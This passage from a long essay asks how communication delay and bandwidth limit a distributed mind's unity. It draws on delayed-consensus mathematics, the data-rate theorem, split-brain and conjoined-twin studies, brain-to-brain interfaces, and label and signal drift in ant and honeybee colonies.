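d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ[*x*ⱼ(*t* − τ) − *x*ᵢ(*t* − τ)].

The limit depends on the network's Laplacian, a square table of numbers. Its diagonal holds the total weight of each part's links, and every other entry is minus the weight of the link between two parts. The eigenvalues of this table are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement would shrink if there were no delay. If λ is the largest of them, the parts reach agreement from every starting position if and only if

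τ < π/(2λ).

For ten parts all linked to one another with a weight of 0.1 per second, λ is 1 per second and the limit is 1.57 seconds.

Delays shorter than that also cause problems. In the noisy version that Hunt and colleagues analysed, the ten parts begin to swing back and forth once the delay exceeds about 0.37 seconds. A one-second delay multiplies the variance of their disagreements by 3.4, and a 1.5-second delay multiplies it by 28.

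The pattern of links also affects how quickly disagreement fades. The table compares three ways to connect ten parts with links of the same weight. The last column gives the time the most persistent disagreement takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial size, assuming no delay.

| Network | Links | Largest eigenvalue (per second) | Longest tolerable delay | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
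| All linked to all | 45 | 1 | 1.57 s | 1 s |
| One hub with nine others | 9 | 1 | 1.57 s | 10 s |
| Ring | 10 | 0.4 | 3.93 s | 26 s |

The ring tolerates more delay because each part reacts to only a few neighbours at once. The hub tolerates no more delay than the fully linked group and takes ten times as long to agree, but in Bennett's formula a hub doubles the size that a conscious system can have. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise engineers not to give any part a very large number of links if the network has to reach consensus. They recommend "small-world" networks, in which a few random shortcuts link distant parts. In a simulation with 100 parts and 300 links, a network with shortcuts reached agreement more than 22 times faster than one with links only between near neighbours.

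A group can also survive a long delay by reacting less strongly. Hunt and colleagues calculated that the best rate of correction is about 0.74 divided by the delay, which for a delay of 4.25 years means correcting about 17 per cent of a disagreement per year. In one of their simulations, the delay was 20 per cent too long for the parts to agree, but they recovered when they communicated less often. The smallest spread the parts can achieve still grows in proportion to the delay, so reacting less strongly prevents wild swings but does not produce close agreement.

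The 1.57-second limit also depends on an assumption that doesn't fit the Earth–Mars mind. In Olfati-Saber and Murray's rule, each part uses out-of-date information about itself as well as about the others. That describes a part that is slow to think or act, but the half on Mars knows its own current goal, and only its information about Earth's goal is delayed.

Hunt and colleagues found that when only the messages are delayed, a fully linked group stays coordinated however long the delay. By their formula, even an unlimited delay raises the variance among ten parts by only about 12 per cent. Any two of the ten receive messages from the same eight others, so they settle near the same outdated values. A pair has no such common source, and the spread between its members grows in proportion to the delay. *Multi-Agent Distributed Coordination Control* (2015), a review of the field, lists other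 results in which consensus survives arbitrarily long delays.

Slow reactions within the parts can therefore disrupt a group more than slow links between them. This counts against any general claim that a group can't stay united once its messages take too long. But a group whose parts agree can still change its goals, because when only messages are delayed, the model does not generally preserve the average of the parts' initial goals.

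### How much information a correction needs

In a random walk, today's gap has no effect on how much tomorrow's moves will add to it. Dennett's two brains were different, because each discrepancy produced a larger one. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step, with some fresh noise added. To keep it bounded, corrections must on average carry more than

log₂(*a*) bits per step.

*On the complexity of linear systems* (2023) describes the data-rate theorem as setting the minimum channel capacity a controller needs to stabilise an unstable system. If a deviation grows by a factor of *a* each hour, the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits an hour, so a deviation that doubles every hour requires more than one bit. For a plain random walk, *a* is 1 and the logarithm is zero, so almost any flow of information is enough.

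As a deviation grows, the range of its possible values widens, and each message to the controller narrows that range. A one-bit message can at best halve it. If the range more than doubles between messages, the controller's uncertainty about the deviation grows at every step.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that the sender must have at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 messages to choose from at each step, where ⌊*a*⌋ is the growth factor *a* rounded down to a whole number. If *a* is at least 1 but less than 2, two messages are enough, and they can mean "too high" and "too low".

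Suppose the growth factor is 1.5, the noise never exceeds 1, and the controller knows that the deviation is at most 10 in either direction. One step of growth could increase it to 15. If the controller learns that the deviation is positive, it pushes down by 7.5, which leaves a deviation of at most 7.5 in either direction, or 8.5 with the noise. Repeating this process lowers the bound to about 7.4 on the next step and eventually to 4. Without corrections, the original deviation would be nearly 58 times as large after ten steps.

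Noise with no maximum size would occasionally push the deviation out of the expected range. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sender check for this from time to time. When it happens, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the deviation again. Their result also holds when messages arrive after a fixed delay or a small fraction of them are lost.

Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to limit a group that already knows which goals it is correcting. Correcting a thousand independent goals, each with a deviation that doubled every hour, would take little more than a thousand bits an hour. NASA's laser link to Psyche could send those bits in about a fifth of a millisecond, even at the lower of the two speeds given earlier.

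Latency is a much greater problem, because the theorem guarantees only that the deviation stays finite, and the deviation keeps doubling while a correction travels. It grows by 29 per cent in the 22 minutes that a signal takes to reach Mars, but by a factor of about 17 million in the day that a signal takes to reach Voyager 1. A group mind with this compounding drift could therefore span the distance to Mars but not to Voyager, whereas one with the random drift of the first model could easily span both.

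Repeated measurements on separated parts would show which kind of drift a real group has. If the variance levels off, a common disposition is limiting how far the parts drift apart. If it grows in proportion to time, the parts are wandering at random, and if it grows exponentially, small differences are growing into larger ones.

### Goals that are not numbers

The largest limitation of all these models is that they treat the self as a number, which it may not be. Goals such as "telescopes" and "town" can't be averaged the way ten scores can. Splitting the budget might produce half a telescope and half a town, which neither side wants. If the parts instead vote yes or no on each question, the group's decisions can contradict one another, as with Pettit's party. A self-model is even harder to place on a scale. The formulas therefore apply best to lasting goals, and only to those that come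 in degrees.

The first model also treats every change as an error. Its centre never learns about the ice, and its next message erases the Martian half's new opinion along with any random drift. In a real group, the Earth half might hear the news and be persuaded by it. The two halves would then agree for the same reasons, which a random walk can't represent. News might also change opinion suddenly. If the ice moved the Martian score by two points in an hour, the gap would exceed the group's tolerance long before the next daily message, even though the average rate of drift was low.

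Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their equations are linear, meaning that each part responds in proportion to the disagreement, and that nonlinear effects are crucial in real applications. A person may ignore small differences and refuse to compromise over large ones. A group of such people could split into two camps that no amount of communication would bring together.

The limit of 0.25 is arbitrary too. At that variance, if the gaps follow a bell curve, the halves differ by more than half a point about a third of the time and by more than a full point about one time in twenty. We can calculate how often a gap of a given size will occur, but not which size makes one self into two, and on Rovane's account no size does so by itself.

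## Evidence from divided and connected brains

There is no formula for how wide a gap must be to make one self into two, but some people have lived for decades with a gap that surgeons made. Since the 1940s, surgeons have treated some severe cases of epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The callosum has 200 million to 800 million fibres, according to Fabri and Polonara (2023). The hemispheres stay joined lower in the brain after the operation, and many patients also keep some smaller bundles of fibres between them. The surgery is now rare, so nearly everything known about split brains comes from a small number of patients whom researchers have tested repeatedly.

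### Divided sight and shared hands

The classic tests depend on how the brain is wired. The right hemisphere receives what lies to the left of the point a person is looking at, and it controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives what lies to the right, and it controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. If a picture appears on one side and vanishes before the eyes can move, only one hemisphere receives it directly.

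Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used this method in the 1960s. Their patients could name a picture shown on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the correct object. A patient known as Joe, shown the word "Texas" on the left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues from both sides of the debate, describes a guessing game Joe played. Experimenters flashed a digit on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the correct number. This looks like two agents in conversation, but it could also be one agent who knows the number, has trouble saying it, and uses the game to find the word.

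The two hemispheres of a divided brain can control the same hand without combining their ideas. When researchers showed a patient called JW the words "hot" and "dog", one to each hemisphere, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) report in *Unifying control over the body* that he never drew a hot dog. When the words were "bow" and "arrow", he drew both, which looks like a combined idea only because the two objects belong together.

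In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients reported whether an object had appeared, where it was, how it was oriented and what it was, using the left hand, the right hand or speech. They did well above chance across the whole visual field with all three kinds of response, contrary to the textbook account, in which each hemisphere can respond only to stimuli in its own half of the field. But they couldn't compare two objects that appeared on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

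If so, that perceiver exists with very little communication between its halves. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto's rough guess was that the separated hemispheres exchange "perhaps 1 bit per second", less than in a normal conversation.

De Haan and colleagues list three ways in which two separated hemispheres might still act as one. Information might cross through the lower brain. Each hemisphere might control the arm on its own side well enough to point. Or one hemisphere might cue the other through the body, for example with a slight movement of the eyes or face. Volz and colleagues favour some mixture of these and see no need for a single perceiver. They cite a patient, LB, who could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted under his breath until a number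 "stood out".

Pinto's group replied that patients have little reason to develop such tricks, because in daily life they move their eyes, so both hemispheres see everything. LB's counting shows that at least one patient did. The group's stronger reply is that a cue carries only about one bit, and several of their tasks needed more. Reaction times could help settle this, but Volz and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper reported none for its spoken answers.

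### A slow route that still works

A later experiment separated two kinds of exchange in a single patient, DDC, who has no corpus callosum and little of another, smaller bundle of fibres. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) showed him two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked whether they matched. He did well when both shapes were on the same side, but no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he did not notice that anything was missing. He was highly confident on 52 per cent of opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of same-side trials, and said the opposite-side trials were easier.

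In the second experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle and then, after a pause, either a question mark or an X. He was asked to report the first shape if he saw a question mark and to answer "X" if he saw an X. He was right on 80.8 per cent of trials when the two items were on opposite sides and 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side. Only the trials with a question mark required him to remember the shape. On those he scored 68.7 and 58.7 per cent respectively, both better than chance.

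Pinto and colleagues propose that the healthy brain has two routes between the hemispheres, and that surgery removes only the fast, automatic one, which carries visual detail through the callosum. The slow, deliberate route that survives carries something more abstract, perhaps the idea "circle" or the word for it. They doubt that the delay alone explains DDC's success, since an earlier patient with a partly cut callosum failed a matching task that also included a delay.

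One patient is little evidence for so large a theory, and the message was only one bit, enough to tell a square from a circle. The experiment shows that a link can carry too little information for comparing images but enough for passing on a conclusion. If the separated hemispheres exchange one bit per second, a small picture of a million bits would take more than eleven days to cross.

### How long the detour takes

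Cutting the callosum makes the link between the hemispheres both slower and narrower. Psychologists have measured the slowdown with a simple test. A light flashes on one side, and the person presses a button as fast as possible. In half the trials, the hemisphere that receives the flash also moves the hand. In the other half, a signal has to cross to the other hemisphere first. The difference in reaction time is an estimate of the crossing time.

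Westerhausen (2022) combined the results of 22 studies of patients in *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*. The extra time people take to respond when a signal must cross between the hemispheres is 2 to 4 milliseconds in healthy people and 36 to 61 milliseconds after a complete cut of the corpus callosum. The detour therefore takes roughly nine to thirty times as long as the direct route, but this is still well within the tenth of a second allowed for a single self in Watts's story, so by that rule a split-brain patient has one self.

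Watts could answer that a bare "something flashed" is too little to hold a self together, and that richer messages take longer. In a study that Volz and colleagues cite, two patients did need an extra 200 to 300 milliseconds to say which of two numbers had appeared on the left. But a narrow link delays long messages however fast each signal travels, so this reply turns the argument about latency into one about bandwidth. The cut reduces bandwidth far more than speed. If each of 250 million fibres carried just one bit per second (an invented figure), the cut would slow the link by a factor of up to thirty and narrow it by a factor of 250 million.

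In a variant of the button test, people respond faster to two flashes, one on each side, than to one. The gain is usually 12 to 30 milliseconds in healthy young adults, and studies consistently find a larger gain in split-brain patients. According to two of the models Westerhausen describes, a quick response needs both hemispheres to be active. Two flashes activate both at once, whereas after a single flash the second hemisphere becomes active only when a signal reaches it by the slow route. If that is right, the separated hemispheres still work together on actions as simple as pressing a button.

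Ringo and colleagues proposed in 1994 that delay also shapes healthy brains. On their account, a task that needs many quick exchanges between the hemispheres of a large brain loses time at every crossing, so it works better if one hemisphere does it alone, and the hemispheres come to specialise. At the crossing times given above, 2 to 4 milliseconds, fifty crossings would take 100 to 200 milliseconds, a long time for someone trying to follow speech. Human hemispheres do specialise, but this is only weak support for the proposal, because specialisation could have other causes. If the proposal is correct, latency changes which hemisphere does which task inside a brain that everybody counts as one self. Pettit's groups adapt in a similar way when they delegate work to committees.

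### One centimetre of fibre

In BT, one of the newest split-brain patients, the surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped with about a centimetre left at the back because an artery was becoming congested (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). That part, the splenium, is supposed to carry mainly visual information, so Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others. They compared him with three patients whose callosum was completely cut.

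| Correct answers when the hemispheres had to share | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are held up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT passed every test, including those of language and of copying patterns with coloured blocks. The other three mostly failed tests that required information to cross between the hemispheres, but did well on the rest. TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, yet when each hand pointed with its own thumb to where it had been touched, the two hands together scored 26 out of 26. Her right hand could not arrange four blocks into a square, which she blamed on her eyesight, but her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

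The researchers worked at the bedside and stopped when a patient became tired or upset, so the numbers are small, which makes it easy to call a patient disconnected. NR named three objects out of five with his left hand, where guessing would give one, and the researchers still count this as chance. He also made hand gestures to spoken commands about equally well with both hands. Even so, the results on touch are hard to dismiss, and none of the three patients showed the unified responding that Pinto's group found. Bekir and colleagues suspect that Pinto's patients used cues. The new patients had also had less time to learn cues, since their surgery was 6 to 34 months in the past, while BT was first tested almost six years after his.

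That difference also matters for BT's result. Earlier patients with only the splenium left did show some disconnections, but researchers tested at least one of them within six months of surgery. Fernandez reports that the team thinks BT's brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibres over the years, and that scans showed some unusual paths running from front to back. Brain scans also support the claim that his hemispheres are coordinated. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in different regions rises and falls together. Patients with some callosum left kept widespread connectivity between the hemispheres, while a complete cut disrupted connectivity throughout the brain.

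Without a remnant of the corpus callosum, time may not be enough to restore connectivity between the hemispheres. *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* followed 22 patients before and after surgery. This connectivity fell sharply, most of all in the frontal and parietal areas that combine information from several senses. In the few patients followed for years, it did not recover.

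Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold for how much of the splenium must remain to prevent disconnections, since JKN, an earlier patient who did show them, may have kept less of it than BT. This would be the kind of tipping point that Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubted every joined system would have. But JKN had lost only some functions. A brain that shares visual but not tactile information between its hemispheres falls between the connected and split patterns, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson's gradual view predicts, unless such brains are still on their way to full recovery.

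Even a small remnant is also a substantial link by most standards. If BT kept even a tenth of 250 million fibres, he has 25 million. His case shows that a mind can lose most of its bandwidth without losing its unity. It doesn't show how little bandwidth would be enough, and it provides almost no evidence about latency, because the tests counted correct answers but did not time them.

### Agreement through the outside world

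Two hemispheres can also look more connected on a scan than they are. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six with a complete cut, at rest and then during 15 minutes of film. Activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together more during the film, which gave both the same signal at once, and this increase extended well beyond the areas that handle sensation and movement.

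Dennett's two brains stayed synchronized in the same way, without exchanging messages. Outside the laboratory, a split-brain patient's hemispheres both see the same surroundings because the eyes keep moving, and both can sense the body's posture and heartbeat. This shared information arrives continuously and quickly. Experimenters have to work hard to interrupt it, using flashes lasting a tenth of a second, blindfolds and eye trackers.

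So the patients are a poor model of a group that has lost contact. Their hemispheres lose one channel but keep another that refreshes them many times a second, whereas the two halves of the Earth–Mars mind would have neither. The patients do show that parts can be refreshed without a direct connection between them, and that in ordinary life a few stable habits of looking around can make up for the loss of hundreds of millions of fibres.

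### One stream, two thinkers, one person

Researchers don't yet know whether a split brain contains one stream of experience or two. Volz and colleagues think two is the simplest interpretation. They cite an experiment in which patients remembered two different visual sequences at once, one on each side, and could match either to a later example. People with an intact callosum could not remember both. In another experiment, patients searched for a target among patterns roughly twice as fast when half the patterns were on each side, while healthy people searched no faster. The patients seem to carry out two searches at once, but the brain does a lot of unconscious work in parallel, so two searches don't necessarily mean two streams of experience.

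Other results point towards one stream. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can tell whether two dots on opposite sides create an impression of movement, and whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. They conclude that the evidence can't yet settle the question. Integrated information theory predicts two subjects after the cut. According to recurrent processing theory, another account of consciousness, a single mind can experience things its brain never integrates, so there could still be only one subject.

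The review proposes a test that would bypass the shared body. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice only through imagination, for example by imagining a particular movement. A scanner would read each hemisphere's choice separately. Two independent choosers should agree about a quarter of the time. A low rate of agreement would be strong evidence against a single agent, but a high rate would be harder to interpret, since two hemispheres with the same history and habits might favour the same option, as two of Shulman's copies might.

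The evidence is clearer for the self-model, and Elizabeth Schechter has built an argument on it. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* she accepts that there are two thinkers, L and R, each with its own thoughts about "I". When the left hand does something odd, L, which does the talking, may say "I didn't mean to do that" or "Why did I do that?", but it never says that somebody else did it.

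Schechter's argument that L and R make up one person starts from abilities that persons have. A person can think of herself as the object of someone else's thoughts, so she can feel shy or embarrassed in front of others. To do this, she must be able to tell herself apart from them. L and R share one body, so they can tell themselves apart from each other only by theorising. R can no more be embarrassed in front of L than someone can be embarrassed in front of their own left hand. Since L and R can't treat each other as persons, they relate to everyone, including each other, as parts of one person.

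Schechter argues that L might not notice a second thinker moving its arm. People who struggle with addiction quit and relapse within hours, over and over, and conclude only that something is wrong with them. A patient who has had years of seizures and then brain surgery has even more reason to expect surprises. DDC's misplaced confidence supports her, because it shows that a large gap between the hemispheres can go unnoticed from within. There is less evidence about R because R rarely speaks, but de Haan and colleagues cite work in which both hemispheres of a split-brain patient recognised the patient's own face.

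If Schechter is right, the link between the hemispheres hardly matters to the self-model, because sharing one body holds it together even when they directly exchange perhaps one bit per second. That favours the rival view for this sense of a self, but not for a group spread over two planets. The Martian half would directly feel and move its own machines, and Earth wouldn't. It could therefore tell itself from Earth in the ordinary way, and recognise Earth's actions as not its own.

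Split brains provide the least evidence about the self in the sense of goals. In the first weeks after surgery, some patients have a hand that seems to act against their wishes. Later, patients and their families report that nothing has changed, and people who meet them find them ordinary. Watts's hemispheres with rival religions don't fit that picture well. Still, de Haan and colleagues note that nobody has systematically observed patients' lives outside the laboratory in much detail. On present evidence, two hemispheres with a cut callosum can go for years without their goals visibly diverging, but they share so much that divergence would be surprising.

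### A delay between sight and touch

None of the surgical cases changes latency alone, but Shimada and colleagues did this in healthy people in a 2009 experiment with the rubber hand illusion. In this illusion, people watch a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand in time with it, and they often come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The experimenters delayed what participants saw relative to what they felt. The illusion was clearly stronger with delays under about 300 milliseconds than with longer ones.

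The amount of information was the same at every delay, so the effect is due to timing, not bandwidth. It concerns the part of the self-model that determines which things a person counts as part of their own body. A robot on Mars would not produce the rubber hand illusion in someone on Earth, because the signals would be delayed by minutes.

This is only weak evidence that delay could divide a self, because a participant who stops feeling that the rubber hand is theirs is still one person. The brain probably treats matching times as a clue that a sight and a touch come from the same event, and a late signal removes that clue. If the parts of a group labelled each message with the time it was sent, they could match events after any delay. They might then keep a shared record of which bodies were theirs, even if no distant body ever felt like their own.

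### Joining two brains

The Hogan twins are the nearest thing to an experiment in joining brains rather than dividing them. A bridge connects their thalami, the relay stations deep in the brain through which most of the senses pass. Watts's *HemiHive, in Hiding* collects reports from journalists and film-makers that the twins share sights and tastes and can plan practical jokes without speaking, which they call "talking in our heads". Their moods reportedly always match, but Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't.

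In the footage Watts has seen, each twin refers to "my sister". Sometimes they call each other "I", and they never say "we". So two people who share senses and some control of their limbs have kept two sets of tastes and, most of the time, two self-models. Watts attributes this to a connection that is too narrow and too low in the brain, but nobody can tell from a single pair of twins whether the narrowness, the position or both are responsible. The comparison with split-brain patients suggests another explanation. The twins have two heads, two faces and two names, and people have addressed them as two since birth.

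When Watts wrote, eleven years after the twins were born, he had found only one academic article about them, which appeared in an undergraduate journal and mostly reviewed older cases. A newspaper described tests in which each twin's brain responded to what the other's eyes saw, but said the researchers had not published them. In 2013 one of the twins' neurologists said it had not yet been shown that the twins shared thoughts as well as sensations. Nothing Watts found gives a figure for the bridge's speed or capacity, so the case can't be used to separate the effects of latency from those of bandwidth.

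Engineers can at least measure the links they build. BrainNet, which appeared in 2019, connected three people at a time to play a game like Tetris. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, describe how it worked:

1. Two players, the Senders, could see the screen. Each decided whether the falling block should turn, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the decision.
2. The decisions went over the internet to a third player, the Receiver, who couldn't see the game. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain delivered each one.
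3. The Receiver decided what to do, and electrodes read that decision too.
4. The Senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed.

Each decision was a yes or a no, so each Sender could pass on at most one bit per round, and the Receiver got at most four bits for a whole block. At the invented rate of one bit per second per fibre, a callosum of 250 million fibres would carry four bits in 16 billionths of a second. The slow step was getting information out of one brain and into another, since the internet can carry a yes or a no almost anywhere on Earth in a fraction of a second.

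Lyreskog and colleagues allow that such tools may so far give us connected minds rather than collective ones. They define a collective mind loosely, as a network of individuals who sense, think or decide together in real time. Only the "strong" forms they describe would create a new joint entity, and nothing in their account of BrainNet suggests that its players formed such an entity. The signals BrainNet sent were also about the game, not the players' identities or desires.

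A better interface between brains might soon carry one bit per second without interruption, which would equal Pinto's guess for a brain with no callosum. Its users seem unlikely to start saying "I" for one another. The hemispheres of a split-brain patient do so with no better a link, but they began long before surgery, when the callosum still connected them.

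## Evidence from insect colonies, slime moulds and cells

Ants and bees have separate bodies with no nerves connecting them, whereas the hemispheres of a split brain share a body that keeps sending both the same information. The insects' signals travel by touch, taste and smell, and can take hours to reach the whole colony. Researchers can divide a colony in half, feed the halves differently for months and then reunite them, so they can measure drift more directly in colonies than in brains.

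### A smell in common

Every ant has a thin waxy coat of hydrocarbons, and nestmates recognise one another by the blend. Bos, Grinsted and Holman (2011), in *Wax On, Wax Off*, describe this coat as a label that other ants compare with a template, a record in the nervous system of which blends to accept. Ants in one colony differ in their genes and surroundings, so their labels would differ too if nothing mixed them. Ants mix their hydrocarbons mostly by grooming and feeding each other mouth to mouth. In the ant *Camponotus aethiops*, Bos and colleagues found that nest soil also carries hydrocarbons from one ant to another, so two ants can refresh each other's labels without meeting.

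Boulay and colleagues (2000) showed how much a related species, *Camponotus fellah*, depends on this exchange. They removed single workers from a colony for a few days to several weeks, then returned them. After a short absence, the workers shared more food with their nestmates than usual, which would speed up the mixing. After the longest absences, nestmates attacked some of the returning workers because their coats had changed so much. Each worker apparently makes a slightly different blend, and only frequent exchange keeps it close to the colony's.

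*Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* describes silverfish that live among ants and take on their odour, which fades within days when the silverfish are kept away from the colony. Workers seized 4 per cent of the silverfish that had stayed in the colony and 26 per cent of those that had spent six days alone.

Drift also depends on who supplies the blend. Some ants capture workers of other species and put them to work. In *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves*, researchers kept captives away from their captors and later returned them. Their former nestmates attacked them about as often as they attacked strangers of the same species. Captors that had lived without captives, and groups containing both species, were not attacked at this rate. Much of the captives' label came from the captors, so it needed regular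 refreshing.

### Ants that eat differently

Liang and Silverman (2000), in *You are what you eat*, reared Argentine ants from the same nest on different insect prey, and the former nestmates became hostile to each other. The ants had absorbed hydrocarbons from their food, which changed both their own chemical labels and how they responded to other ants.

Buczkowski and Silverman (2006), in *Geographical variation in Argentine ant aggression behaviour*, repeated the test with seven colonies from California and eleven from the southeastern United States. They took two groups of 5,000 workers from each colony and fed one group German cockroaches and the other brown-banded cockroaches. Then they placed single ants among their former nestmates and scored the most aggressive reaction from 0 (ignoring) to 4 (prolonged fighting). After 12 days, the Californian colonies averaged 2.9 and the southeastern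 ones 1.8. Neither average rose significantly over the next five months. About two in ten introductions in the Californian colonies ended with a dead ant, but none did in the southeastern ones. The southeastern ants already carried more of the hydrocarbons found in brown-banded cockroaches, so the new diets may have changed their labels less.

Separation without a change of diet had no effect. Buczkowski and Silverman divided a colony of 20,000 workers from North Carolina and kept the halves apart for six months on the same food. No workers fought in 60 introductions. The colony belonged to the less aggressive southeastern population, so a Californian colony might have behaved differently, but the result counts against the premise that parts that act separately always drift apart. Like Dennett's two brains before they diverged, the halves had started out alike and received the same input.

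Renewed contact can repair this kind of drift if it comes soon enough. In *Colony disassociation following diet partitioning in a unicolonial ant*, Silverman and Liang (2001) separated parts of a colony, fed them different prey and later joined the nests with a bridge. Parts that had spent less than 28 days apart reunited, and their workers came to carry hydrocarbons from both kinds of prey. Parts that had been separated for 28 days or more stayed apart for at least another 28 days despite the bridge.

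The two experiments suggest that a group has more than one drift time. Single Californian ants were attacked after 12 days of separation, but whole nests could still reunite somewhat later. In between, the parts treat each other as strangers, but enough contact can still restore their common label. Later it can't, probably because ants that fight don't groom or feed each other, which is how the label would be restored. The simple models of drift leave out this effect because in them a message works equally well however wide the gap has become. If the Earth–Mars mind behaved like these ants, its two halves could emerge from a long blackout receiving each other's messages perfectly but ignoring them.

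Labels can also match across distances too great for any exchange between the ants. Buczkowski and Silverman collected their Californian ants along a 700-kilometre line through the territory of a supercolony, a population in which ants from different nests tolerate one another. An ant walking at one centimetre per second would take more than two years to cover that distance. The ants at the two ends probably accept each other because they have inherited similar labels. In South Africa, Mothapo and Wossler (2016, *You are Not Always What You Eat*) found that diet did not override the inborn part of the label in ants from two supercolonies.

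A supercolony is therefore a good example of a distributed self, held together by common design, like parts that each keep a copy of a charter. But the common label only determines whom an ant will attack, and the ants at opposite ends of California share no plans.

### The queen's signal

A honeybee colony comes closer to sharing a goal. Its queen gives off a blend of chemicals that inhibits workers from rearing other queens and helps keep them from laying eggs. *Queen Substance Dispersal by Messenger Workers in Honeybee Colonies* (Seeley, 1979) explains how this signal reaches thousands of bees in a dark nest.

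He divided hives in two, with about 4,000 bees on each side, and tied a queen on a short leash in one half so she couldn't reach the partition. When the partition was a single wire screen, bees could touch through it, and workers on the far side started significantly fewer queen cells than workers in a similar hive with no queen. When he used two screens 11 millimetres apart, only odours could pass, and the queen's presence made no significant difference. Workers therefore have to pass the signal on by touch.

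Seeley then followed a queen through a glass-walled hive for 15 hours. In any 10 hours she met only about 35 per cent of the workers around the brood, so most of them must have received her signal from other bees. Workers that had spent more than half a minute with her behaved like messengers. In the next half-hour they walked faster than other bees of their age and touched an average of 56 nestmates with their antennae, but gave food to only about two. A hundred messengers would make about 5,600 contacts in that time, though many of these would be with the same bees.

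Workers react within hours when the signal stops. Seeley removed the queens from six colonies and found an average of two new queen cells in each after 10 hours, and more than six after 24. Six colonies that he opened without removing the queens had none. *Chemical Communication in the Honey Bee Society* (2014) gives a range of 12 to 24 hours. Workers make an emergency queen by giving special food to a young larva that the old queen left behind. They must do this within six days, according to *Classifying the Biological Status of Honeybee Workers Using Gas Sensors*. The new queen needs 16 days to develop and roughly two weeks more to mate and begin laying.

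Rearing a new queen doesn't count as drift, because it is how the colony repairs itself. Workers take a lack of messages as a sign that the queen is gone, and they can be wrong. In Seeley's hives, some workers behind the single screen started queen cells although a living queen was a few centimetres away. In a crowded colony, workers at the edge of the nest receive less of the queen's signal, which encourages the colony to rear a second queen and divide. This resembles the argument from speed, in which a group that grows too large to keep its members up to date becomes two groups. But bee colonies reproduce by dividing, so the division is hardly a breakdown.

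The signal also carries information about the queen's health. In *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production*, McAfee, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found that heavily infected queens in a cage trial made less methyl oleate, one ingredient of the signal. In a field trial with 30 colonies that had lost their queens, a synthetic blend containing methyl oleate significantly reduced the number of new queen cells, but a standard blend without it did not. A queen can thus be present and in contact with her workers and still lose their support, and faster transmission of the signal would only let them detect her poor health sooner.

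### When workers lay their own eggs

Worker egg-laying is a clearer case of drift in goals. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. In a colony with a queen, very few workers lay eggs, and other workers eat most of those eggs, a behaviour biologists call policing.

If the colony fails to replace its queen, both restraints weaken. In *The timing of worker reproduction and breakdown of policing behaviour*, Miller and Ratnieks (2001) removed queens and observed the colonies for four weeks. Workers' ovaries developed and egg-laying increased, while egg removal generally rose at first and then fell or levelled off. Beekeepers usually expect workers to start laying after about three or four weeks. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002) report that between 5 and 24 per cent of workers in such colonies activate their ovaries. The colony normally rears a last batch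 of males and then dies out.

Egg-laying workers can revert when they are exposed to a queen again. *Chemical Communication in the Honey Bee Society* cites an experiment in which researchers moved such workers into other colonies. The workers' ovaries shrank if the new colony had a queen but not if it had none. Moving them was therefore not enough, which supports the premise that undoing drift requires refresh. Some effects also depend on when the signal arrives. Synthetic queen signal prevents workers from starting to rear new queens if they receive it within a day of losing their queen, but it has no effect four days later, when they have already begun.

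In other species, workers without a queen take longer to start laying eggs. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports that queenless *C. floridanus* workers laid their first eggs only after about 60 days, and that 32 to 58 per cent of groups laid none within 160 days.

| Separated animals | What they lost | Time until a difference showed |
|---|---|---|
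| Silverfish living with ants | Contact with their hosts | 6 days or less |
| Argentine ants, California | Contact and a common diet | 12 days or less |
| Honeybee workers | Their queen | Within about 4 weeks, for egg-laying |
| *Camponotus floridanus* workers | Their queen | About 60 days, for egg-laying |
| Argentine ants, North Carolina | Contact only | None in 6 months |

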